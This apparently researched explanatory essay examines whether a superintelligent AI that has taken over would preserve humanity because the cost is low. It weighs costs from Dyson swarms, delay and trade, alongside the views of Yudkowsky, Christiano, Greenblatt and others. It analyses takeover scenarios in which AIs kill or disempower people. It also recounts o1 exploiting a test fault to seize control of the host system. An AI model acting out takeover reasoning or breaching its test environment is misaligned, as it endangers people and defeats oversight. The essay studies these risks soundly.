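# Does the low cost of preserving humanity make a powerful AI likely to preserve it?

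## What is the low-cost argument?

The low-cost argument is that if AI systems came to hold far more power than humanity does, they would probably keep humans alive, because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of the resources they could control. Careful defenders of the argument and its best-known critics agree that the fraction is tiny, and that this alone would not save anyone. They disagree about whether a powerful AI would have any reason to use its resources that way.

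A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In one of the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, Nate Soares defines it more strictly as "smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task". Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence.

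An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers intended. Alignment is the work of preventing this. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes alignment as making a system "care" enough about humans not to harm them. An AI can be misaligned without malice, such as one whose goal is to build ever more factories and which has no feelings about people.

Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power without humans having agreed to it. Ryan Greenblatt uses the word in much this sense in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), excluding cases where AIs acquire power through deals with humans and largely keep those deals. The low-cost argument matters most after a takeover, when people can no longer bargain with the AIs or shut them down, and their survival depends on what the AIs choose. Survivors may still have no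 say over their own future, a condition called disempowerment.

Indifference, which means giving human survival no weight for or against, is enough for an AI to kill people. Greenblatt expects the deaths to be mostly a by-product of industrial expansion, the rapid growth of AI-run industry on Earth and in space, which could boil the oceans or strip the biosphere for energy and material. Soares adds, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that if an AI encloses the Sun to collect its light, Earth will freeze unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

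### The popular version and the full one

Most people encounter the argument as the claim that the solar system is so large that AIs will not need Earth. The physicist Frank Tipler made almost exactly this argument in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015). He argued that humans live in a thin shell of air around one small planet, while AIs will have the entire universe, so AIs "will leave the Earth, and never look back". Tipler also expected AIs to be peaceable by temperament, but he offered the abundance of space as a separate reason.

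The same fact can also support a less comforting conclusion. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, told a United Nations summit that most resources are in space and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. "It's not going to stay like that," he added, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He predicted that AIs would spread across the galaxy where humans cannot follow, but he did not conclude that they would leave the Sun alone. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), makes a related but more modest argument. He wants people to speed up the development of space so that AIs and humans compete less over scarce resources. He separately proposes letting AIs rewrite their own desires until they are content with little.

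The popular version is missing most of its steps. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Preserving humanity would cost a superintelligence a tiny share of its resources.
2. The superintelligence gives human survival some positive weight.
3. That weight exceeds the cost.
4. The superintelligence carries the choice out.

If all four hold, humanity survives. "The solar system is large" supports only the claim about cost.

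A little algebra makes the gap plain. Let *c* be the share of its resources that the AI would give up, *V* the value it places on everything those resources could otherwise bring it, and *w* the worth it attaches to human survival. If value rises in proportion to resources, the AI will choose to spare humanity only when

*w* > *c* × *V*.

If *c* is a billionth, the inequality can hold even when *w* is tiny compared with *V*. But it fails for any *c* above zero if *w* is zero. A larger solar system would reduce *c* without changing *w*.

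### The billionaire and the $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made this point without the algebra in a September 2024 Twitter thread arguing against "e/accs" (effective accelerationists), who want AI developed as fast as possible. MIRI republished the thread as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

Suppose a superintelligence builds a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much or all of its light. To keep Earth alive, it must leave a gap that lets sunlight reach the planet. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million metres and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so Earth intercepts π*r*² out of a sphere of 4π*d*². The AI would therefore forgo roughly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate,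 is $77.18. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault would refuse if asked for that amount.

Yudkowsky claims only that a powerful mind will not, by default, give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He does not claim that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants the cookie, and very little on his $170 billion. Yudkowsky has much less money and could also spend $77 on a Lego set if he wanted one.

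Conversely, he argues that if developers could make an AI want humans to live, they would hardly need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion people would need about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone.

Yudkowsky also rejects the subtler hope that an AI with such vast resources would eventually do everything that takes only a tiny share of them. If Arnault spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before he had done three billion of them, and there are far more things than that to do with $77. The low cost of preserving humanity therefore doesn't give an AI a reason to choose it over other low-cost options. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. You could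 easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost surely don't, and most people don't spare the sugar that would keep the nearest anthill fed.

None of this addresses whether an AI *would* care about humans. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere that it would not. The Arnault analogy only counters the inference that humans would be safe because an AI's resources are large. Readers complained that the essay's original title overstated its argument, and the people who had posted the essay changed the title, as they explain in the comments on *The Sun is big*.

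Other readers disputed the analogy with Arnault. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, where the essay first appeared as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one pointed out that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another asked readers to suppose that you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into one that makes $170 billion. If you asked him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve, the real Arnault would probably agree, since you would be asking to keep something you already had. A third reader thought he would pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

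Each of these objections gives Arnault a reason to give, whether generosity, a debt to the founder or pity, so Yudkowsky's narrow point still holds. The analogy is weaker when applied more widely, because a stranger asking for cash is about the least sympathetic case Yudkowsky could have picked, and it doesn't show how often powerful minds have reasons like these.

### When a tiny motive is enough

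Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had already made a much better case for survival in a comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Because that gain is so small, he argued, even a tiny preference about humans would outweigh it.

Christiano then compares this with what people spend money on. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he argues that most societies would spend far more than that on many odd aims, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods who they are fairly sure do not exist. He suspects that most minds have messy preferences, and he sees many ways for such a mind to end up caring a little about the civilization that created it. He acknowledges that a tiny wish for humans to be gone would be just as decisive.

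Greenblatt defends the same position. He estimates that keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would take probably well under a billionth of the resources AIs will eventually reach, so slight concern, meaning a willingness to give up about that share, could be enough. He guesses there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive of this kind.

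Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano finds this reassuring. Greenblatt still expects about half of all living people to die if AIs take over, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Christiano thought the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50% than 99%. A small motive to preserve humanity may restrain an AI that would otherwise kill people as a side effect of using the planet's resources, but it will rarely stop one that finds mass killing useful for winning power or that wants people dead.

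An AI could also sincerely like humans and still not preserve them. One reader of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* observed that a billionth of the reachable galaxies might still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI could like humans mildly but want the galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means caring enough to give up that billionth. That is a fair definition, but it includes the third premise in the second, which makes an AI that satisfies the second less likely. He also grants that human organisations almost never do a good job on very small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other business. An AI might do better, or it might never get round to preserving humanity.

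So the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Greenblatt accepts that AIs with no motive at all to keep humans alive would let them all die. Soares accepts that an AI would spare humans if it preferred having them around to anything it could build from their parts, but he thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as fully solving alignment.

### Concern, usefulness and payment

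A motive to preserve humans could come from three places, and they are worth keeping apart because they fail under different conditions.

Concern means that the AI values human survival, or what humans want, for its own sake. Christiano mostly has this in mind, and people working on alignment hope to produce it.

Usefulness means that living humans serve some other goal of the AI's. Elon Musk relied on it when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that an AI built to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He said that eliminating people would gain the AI a very small number of extra robots and lose it the information associated with humanity. This is a version of the low-cost argument in which the AI's motive is curiosity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replied that being more interesting than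 rocks isn't enough, because humans would have to be more interesting than everything else the AI could make with the same energy. Soares uses horses as an example of what happens when usefulness ends. Their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and the remaining horses are kept out of concern, because some people like them.

Payment means that someone else who cares about humans gives the AI something it wants in return for preserving them. Greenblatt suggests that payment could come from aliens the AI might one day meet, or through "acausal" trade, in which parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record human brains and sell the records to aliens. Such a sale might preserve something of humanity without keeping anyone alive on Earth.

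### What would count as evidence from the past

No one can observe a superintelligence making this choice, so both sides argue, rather casually, from how powerful societies have treated weaker creatures and peoples. Musk told Patel that humans could exterminate all chimpanzees but have given them protected zones instead. A commenter on *The Sun is big*, writing as a future AI, drew the opposite lesson, saying that humans spent hardly anything on preserving Neanderthals or chimpanzees and set aside "occasional low-value fragments for national parks".

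Anyone can find an example to suit. To learn more than that, one needs a rule for which cases bear on the argument at all. Call a species or people cheaply saveable if a known measure, costing a tiny share of the responsible society's means, would probably have saved it. Four questions decide whether a case qualifies:

1. Was the danger known to people who could have acted?
2. What would rescue have cost?
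3. What were the society's means?
4. Would rescue probably have worked?

A society that didn't know a bird was dying out did not choose to let it disappear. If an untreatable disease was killing the birds, wanting to save them would have made little difference. The cost of saving a species includes what the society would have given up, such as farmland left unploughed, as well as the wardens' wages. Counting only the wages would make nearly every lost species look cheap to save. Dividing the full cost by the society's means gives a share to compare with the AI's. For example, a scheme that costs $1 million a year takes a millionth of a country's $1 trillion annual income.

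A society that refused to spend a millionth of its resources on saving a species or people might still have spent a billionth, which is a thousand times less. With that caveat, any species or people that died out when it could have been saved with few resources counts against the popular version of the argument, which treats low cost as enough. Such a case doesn't show whether the powerful didn't care at all, cared too little to give up even a small amount, or cared enough but never acted. Where they did spend the resources, it matters who wanted the rescue and why.

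## How little would it cost to keep humanity alive?

Keeping Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of the resources that a patient AI with no rivals could eventually reach. Keeping only human bodies alive, or only copies of human minds, would take even less. For an AI that intends to spread across the universe, nearly all of the loss would come from delay, though popular versions of the argument focus on sunlight.

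### Four things an AI could preserve

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Here is roughly how much of that each form of preservation would use.

| What the AI keeps | What it needs | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| An intact Earth | The sunlight that reaches it now, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Eight billion people in shelters | 800 gigawatts for their bodies, perhaps 1,000 times that with food, air and heat | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹² |
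| Uploads (computer emulations of people's brains) | 160 gigawatts, if they run as efficiently as brains | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Stored data from which people might be rebuilt | About 130 grams of diamond | Almost nothing, once written |

The first row is the share behind Yudkowsky's $77, about one part in 2.2 billion.

Keeping people alive would take more than the 800 gigawatts in the second row, because growing crops under lamps wastes most of the energy and a sealed shelter also needs air, water and heat. The factor of 1,000 is a guess meant to be generous. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Toby Ord, 2021) estimates that human civilisation today runs on about 12 trillion watts, only 15 times what human bodies use. Building material might matter more than energy. At ten tonnes of shelter per person, the AI would need 80 billion tonnes, about a quarter of a billionth of the mass of Mercury.

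A human brain runs on just 20 watts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. That figure is a benchmark for the power needed to run an uploaded person. No one has emulated a human brain, so we don't know whether a machine could match it, though a superintelligence might well do better.

The diamond comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates that a diamond encoding ones and zeros as two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. The paper allows 100 terabytes for the connections in one brain, so eight billion brains would fit in 130 grams. DNA, which people have already used to store data, would take about seven kilograms. Storage would therefore need very little material, and most of the resources would go into scanning the brains before they are destroyed.

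An AI that kept people alive would also have to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. If a guard ran on as little power as a brain, ten guards would add 200 watts per person, and the total would be less than one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

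Greenblatt ranks the options in the same order in his notes for Redwood Research. He estimates that keeping Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and uploading people about a trillionth or less. These shares are hard to compare with the table's, because he measures against everything the AI might ever reach and expects the largest loss to come from delay. An AI willing to give up a trillionth of its resources but not a billionth would have reason to scan everyone's brain and still boil the oceans. Humanity would then survive only if an upload counts as survival.

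### Why a hole in the swarm may cost more than $77

Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault, in the essay that MIRI republished, prices only the light that Earth intercepts. It leaves out the engineering.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an AI might build a Dyson swarm out of Mercury. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock, turn it into collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun, and the new collectors beam back power for more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

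- collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch;
- a tenth of the delivered energy goes into launching material;
- half of the planet is usable;
- each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. People on Earth would see little change in the Sun for decades and then lose most of their daylight within a few years.

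The AI could leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, but the gap would have to follow Earth. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days and Earth takes 365, so each collector in Earth's plane would cross the line between Earth and the Sun about every 116 days. Each time, it would have to move aside or turn edge-on. This is why a note on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls such a gap possible but hard to set up.

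A simpler design leaves a permanent ring clear, wide enough for sunlight to reach Earth all year. If *r* is Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the ring is 2*r*/*d* radians wide and takes up *r*/*d* of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 94,000 times the share taken by a hole that follows Earth. The equivalent share of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million for the ring, compared with $77 for the hole.

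Both of those figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as Earth, so a collector can cover part of the Sun's face while sitting well away from the centre line. For people on Earth to see the whole disc through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the moving hole would have to take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and the permanent ring about 0.7%. Arnault would then pay over $2 million for the hole or over $1 billion for the ring. Most of the light coming through would miss Earth. To catch that light, the AI would have to build a second layer of collectors farther out, which would bring the energy it gives up back down towards 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

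Another option is collectors that don't orbit. Wikipedia's *Dyson sphere* describes "statites", satellites with enormous light sails that hover because the pressure of sunlight cancels the Sun's gravity. A gap between statites could follow Earth without anything crossing it. Statites would have to weigh only about a gram per square metre, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's budget allows almost four kilograms.

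A swarm would also heat Earth, because it eventually gives off the energy it uses as infrared radiation. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it used to receive in sunlight. With the sunlight coming through the hole, the total would roughly double. Temperature rises with the fourth root of power, so Earth would end up about 50°C hotter. That would make most of the planet unlivable, so even an AI that left a perfect hole would also have to radiate the swarm's heat away from Earth.

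The physicist Ian Marius Peters (2025) modelled the problem for swarms of solar panels in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. A complete swarm near Earth's orbit would heat Earth by 140 degrees, according to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*. Peters found that life on Earth could persist only if the structure were outside Earth's orbit. A partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than three degrees, but people would still need a way to control the planet's temperature.

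Peters arrived at 4% by asking how much silicon the solar system could supply, and his panels need to stay cool to work. Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses mirrors and heat engines, mostly made of iron. So Peters's figure doesn't show that an AI would have to give up 96% of the Sun's energy to spare Earth. If it did, the low-cost argument would fail. But with other designs, as with Peters's, the AI must plan for Earth's climate as well as its daylight.

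Upkeep never ends either. Broken collectors stay in orbit and drift, so a gap that nobody maintains would gradually become cluttered.

A hole therefore looks like a poor way to keep Earth alive. The AI could instead close the swarm and send light to Earth with mirrors. The LessWrong question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* includes this suggestion, on the grounds that an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect some sunlight using few resources. Even if the AI converted sunlight to electricity at Armstrong and Sandberg's one-third efficiency and used it to power perfectly efficient lamps, replacing Earth's daylight would take about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. It might take less, since the swarm's own infrared could keep Earth warm and the AI would only have to supply the light that plants use.

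### Lost galaxies

A billionth of the Sun's output overstates what an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system would give up. Ord estimates that Earth receives 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and that all the stars a civilisation starting from here could ever affect give off 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth's share of that total is about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Even the wasteful ring's 0.7% of the Sun would be a negligible share.

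Time is different, because the AI can't get it back. The expansion of space is accelerating, so every year some galaxies become too distant for anything leaving Earth to reach, even at the speed of light. Ord calculates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, out of about 20 billion. By volume, the reachable region shrinks by about one part in five billion a year. Ships slower than light would reach fewer galaxies, but the proportion lost each year is nearly the same for any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

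So how long would preserving humanity hold an AI up? Christiano guessed "more like a month than a year" for keeping Earth livable during rapid industrial growth. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. Ord's rate turns these guesses into prices:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| Two days | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
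| One year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Five years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

If either man's estimate of the delay is right, the cost is well under a billionth, as both claim. Christiano's range for what an AI gains by killing everyone, a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to a delay of two days to five years.

An AI that stayed in the solar system would, by coincidence, lose almost the same fraction of its resources for each year of delay. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of its output is about one part in five billion of what remains. For such an AI, leaving Earth its sunlight would matter more than a short delay. Over all that time, the AI would give up as much of the Sun's output as it would lose by starting about two years late.

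### Where the delay would come from

Letting Earth keep its sunlight would barely delay a powerful AI's expansion into space. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching self-copying probes, each carrying 30 grams of machinery, at every galaxy they could reach would take, at most, about six hours of the Sun's output. Sparing Earth's sunlight during the launch would delay its completion by about ten microseconds. They also consider probes that carry 500 tonnes of machinery, which could take as long as 11,400 years to launch, and sparing Earth's sunlight would then add less than three minutes.

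The AI would also lose little energy by not burning forests and people. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the life on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches the planet, which the Sun emits in less than a thousandth of a second.

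An AI would give up the most by holding back on Earth at the beginning. It starts out here, where the factories are, and could grow faster if it didn't have to keep the planet livable. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions oceans it could boil off to cool its computers and rock it could turn into probes. A commenter under *On eating the sun* argues that the real sacrifice is to refrain from bulldozing Earth straight away to make it "a maximally efficient industrial powerhouse". Christiano considers the damage rapid industrialization would do to Earth's climate much more important than the Dyson swarm, and more plausible.

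If machines on Earth gave off heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight, they would warm the planet by about 1°C before any feedbacks. That is about 140 times the power humanity uses now, so industry's power use could double roughly seven times before its heat alone caused that much warming. An AI that cared about the climate would then have to grow mostly in space.

How much the AI would lose by sparing Earth depends on how fast its industry doubles. If sparing Earth left its space industry at a thousandth of the size it would otherwise have reached by then, the AI would be about ten doublings behind (2^10 ≈ 1,000).

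Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the stock of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. At one doubling a week, the AI loses ten weeks, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who studies risks from AI at the funder Coefficient Giving, arrives at a much slower rate. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without further breakthroughs. At that pace, the AI loses ten years and two billionths of the galaxies, which is more than an AI with only slight concern for humanity would give up.

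So preserving humanity would delay an AI more if its industry grew slowly. The thousandfold handicap is only an illustration and may be far too large, since Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows from a single square kilometre of panels. But it shows that the claim of a month's delay depends on industry that doubles very fast, or on an AI that barely needs Earth. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that almost nobody has worked out how hard projects such as Dyson swarms would be for an army of AIs. The only public attempt they know of is also Binder's, an analysis of a minimal solar power system that robots would build and that could double on the scale of weeks.

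A patient AI might want to spend months or years designing better spacecraft anyway. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft even one part in five billion faster, or improves the odds of a successful launch by as much. If the AI did wait, it would lose very little by sparing Earth in the meantime.

### When a month is expensive

These estimates assume that the AI values a galaxy it reaches in ten billion years as much as one it reaches tomorrow. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year, which is patient by most people's standards, would lose about 0.08% of the value of everything by starting a month late. That is 50 million times the share it would lose in galaxies. A month's delay would lose it less than a billionth of the value only if its discount rate were below about one part in 80 million a year.

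The low-cost argument requires this extraordinary patience whenever the AI cares only slightly about humans. Greenblatt acknowledges the problem and replies that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would care less about power that benefits it only years later, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. This makes impatient AIs a smaller part of the danger, but it doesn't make preserving humanity any less costly for one that has already taken over.

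An AI with rivals can lose even more by delaying. If two AIs have equally large industries that double every week, and one pauses for a month to spare Earth, the other becomes nearly 20 times as large. The first AI's share of their combined industry falls from 50% to about 5%. With Binder's yearly doubling, it still loses about 3% of what it would have held, which is 30 million times a billionth. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about his work, Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable. Christiano thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was a conflict between AIs, in which a few days' lead can decide who gets most of the resources.

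## Could an AI that cares nothing for humans still have reason to spare them?

An AI that doesn't care whether humans survive won't use even a billionth of its resources to preserve them unless it gets something in return. It might spare people for as long as it needs their work, but that need would probably end once machines could do the same jobs. After that, it would have reason to spare them only if someone outside Earth offered it something in exchange, and nobody knows whether anyone exists who would.

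### What an indifferent AI would do

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would gain from burning the biosphere whenever that yields more energy than it takes to collect. People often object that an AI wouldn't bother, because the energy in forests and bodies is trivial next to the Sun's. Soares answers that the AI can use both. If clearing a forest takes 10 units of energy and the wood yields 100, the AI gains 90 units, even if it already has a trillion from the Sun.

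People could also die even if the AI never tried to harm them. Its factories could make the Earth too hot to live on, or its solar collectors could block the sunlight and make it too cold.

Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. Shulman thinks superintelligent guards would use little energy, and points out that they could also look after people's habitat and run its machinery. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and still face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

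Shulman has in mind an AI with at least a weak reason to keep people alive, such as trade, science or worry about how other powerful beings might react. If guarding people takes few resources, that AI would spare them, because the danger they pose would no longer outweigh its reason to keep them. An AI with no such reason would compare the resources needed to guard people for as long as they exist with those needed to kill them once.

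The danger is greatest while the AI is still fairly weak. Christiano expects that a weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, or might be unable to make itself safe from people without killing them. But Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that an AI may want human allies for a while, and killing fewer people would help it keep them. He guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the struggle for power would still kill about a quarter of humanity on average.

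### An AI that wants little

All this assumes the AI always has a use for more energy. An AI that needed only a few gigawatts might leave Earth alone even if it cared about no one there.

In the essay that MIRI republished, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that the company that built it would call it a failure and build another, because companies want AIs that solve hard problems. Training on hard problems, he argues, produces AIs that don't give up easily.

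His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 by asking it to break into a computer program and retrieve hidden text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a second fault that gave it control over the system running the test, and restarted the program with an instruction to print the text. This is good evidence that training can make a model persist at a set task, but weaker evidence that an AI would want the whole Sun.

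Yudkowsky has two other arguments that powerful AI would end up seeking more and more resources. If training leaves an AI with a hundred strange goals, it only takes one that can always be advanced a little further with a little more energy. And an AI content with very little might still build an ambitious successor, since that could be the way to get its work done with the least effort.

Greenblatt argues that if there are several AIs and some want rapid expansion, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others actively fight it. So one AI's lack of interest in rapid expansion would protect people only if that AI could also restrain the others.

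### Why gains from trade don't protect the weaker side

Humans might instead make themselves worth keeping by trading with the AI. One reason for optimism from economics is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

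| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 | |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 | |
| For 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 | 76 |
| For 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 | 70 |

Without trade, Freedonia works 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and no buns. Both still end up with what they wanted, and together they save six hours.

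The trade works because making one hot dog takes Freedonia as long as making 2.25 buns, but takes Sylvania only as long as making 1.5. At a price of two buns per hot dog, Freedonia gains by buying hot dogs and Sylvania gains by selling them.

But the table compares trade only with no trade. Suppose that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields, that farming them with its own machines would save it three hours, and that the fighting would cost it one. Conquest then saves Freedonia two hours and trade saves it one. Ricardo's law still holds, and Sylvania still loses its fields. The stronger side has a selfish reason to trade only if

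gain from trade > value of what it could seize − cost of seizing it.

Yudkowsky argues that when Europeans conquered the Americas, the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land the inhabitants lived on.

For a superintelligence, the right-hand side could be large. Earth receives about 21 million watts of sunlight per person. If machines could run a mind on 20 watts, as the brain does, the AI could run about a million minds on each person's share. For the AI to gain by keeping people on an intact Earth, each person would have to be worth more to it, on average, than a million such minds. If the AI kept only their bodies alive, at 100 watts each, each person would still have to be worth more to it than five such minds.

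Yudkowsky also points out that the law of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Once a truck could haul a load for less than the price of a horse's hay, no employer would pay enough for the horse's work to cover its feed. Horses were slaughtered even though they still had a comparative advantage in something.

Soares argues that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful. He argues that an AI would likewise stop trading with humans once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

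The economists Growiec and Prettner study what happens to growth and wages when machines can do every economically valuable task better than people. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), they argue that people will then find work only while they cost less than the machines, and that the machines will eventually become cheaper.

Unlike horses, people own property, so someone whose labour is worthless can still live on rent. After a takeover, though, people would own land only for as long as the AI chose not to take it.

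### An AI that would rather tax than steal

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that even a thief with no conscience has reason to hold back. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips and gives human welfare zero weight. It needs zinc, which humans own. As long as governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then drops the assumption that governments can punish theft and makes the humans' position worse step by step.

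He begins with several equally strong AIs, each in control of its own territory. If the local AI takes everything, people flee to a rival and take some of their ability to make zinc with them. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later round once people have left, and *T* what it gets per round by taking a smaller cut so that they stay. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values the next round compared with this one. The AI settles for the smaller cut if

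*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI holds back when *δ* is at least one half. It gives up 4 now to avoid losing 4 in every later round.

Thompson next supposes that people have nowhere to flee. The same inequality applies, because people who lose everything have no reason to make as much zinc again. A patient AI would therefore tax them, as a rational autocrat would. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He worries that developers could encourage AIs to loot by making them short-sighted in the hope that they will seek less power. He grants that his autocrat might be a slave-owner, but argues that it would still give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output.

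In Thompson's bleakest version, the AI gets one chance to take anything. People respond by making only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. If a purchase is worth 5 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 4, the AI will pay in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the purchase's value to it by no more than a fifth. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone, and they remain poor.

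### What if the AI can make its own zinc?

Each version depends on humans making something that the AI can't get with fewer resources without them. Thompson defends this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better at making zinc, he argues, it would leave that work to humans because its thinking would be more valuable elsewhere, for instance in interstellar engineering.

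This compares human miners with the AI's own attention, but the AI could build simple mining machines that need very little of it. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI spends *K* on machines that bring in *M* in every later round. Sparing people is then the better choice only if

*T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)(*S* − *K*) + *δM*.

If *S* stays at 10 and *T* at 6, but *K* is 5 and *M* is 8, the condition becomes 6 ≥ 5 + 3*δ*, so the AI spares people only if *δ* is at most one third. A more patient AI now has less reason to spare them. An impatient AI would put up with human miners to avoid the initial loss from replacing them, while a patient one would accept that loss to get the extra zinc forever.

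*M* could well be larger than *T*. A tax has to leave people enough to live on, and people take up land and energy that machines could use. Thompson's result holds if human output stays valuable, but it may not stay valuable once a superintelligence has a large robot workforce.

Competition between AIs has the same problem, since an AI would take in refugees from a rival only if it wanted their work. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that several AIs could agree on how to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Growiec and Prettner also expect a lasting balance of power between rival AIs to be bad for people's access to resources. People would gain little leverage by refusing to produce zinc for an AI that has its own.

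Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He suggests that people could pay it to limit the damage it does, and that the worse the damage, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. However hard they tried, they would still need something to offer that the AI couldn't make for itself or take.

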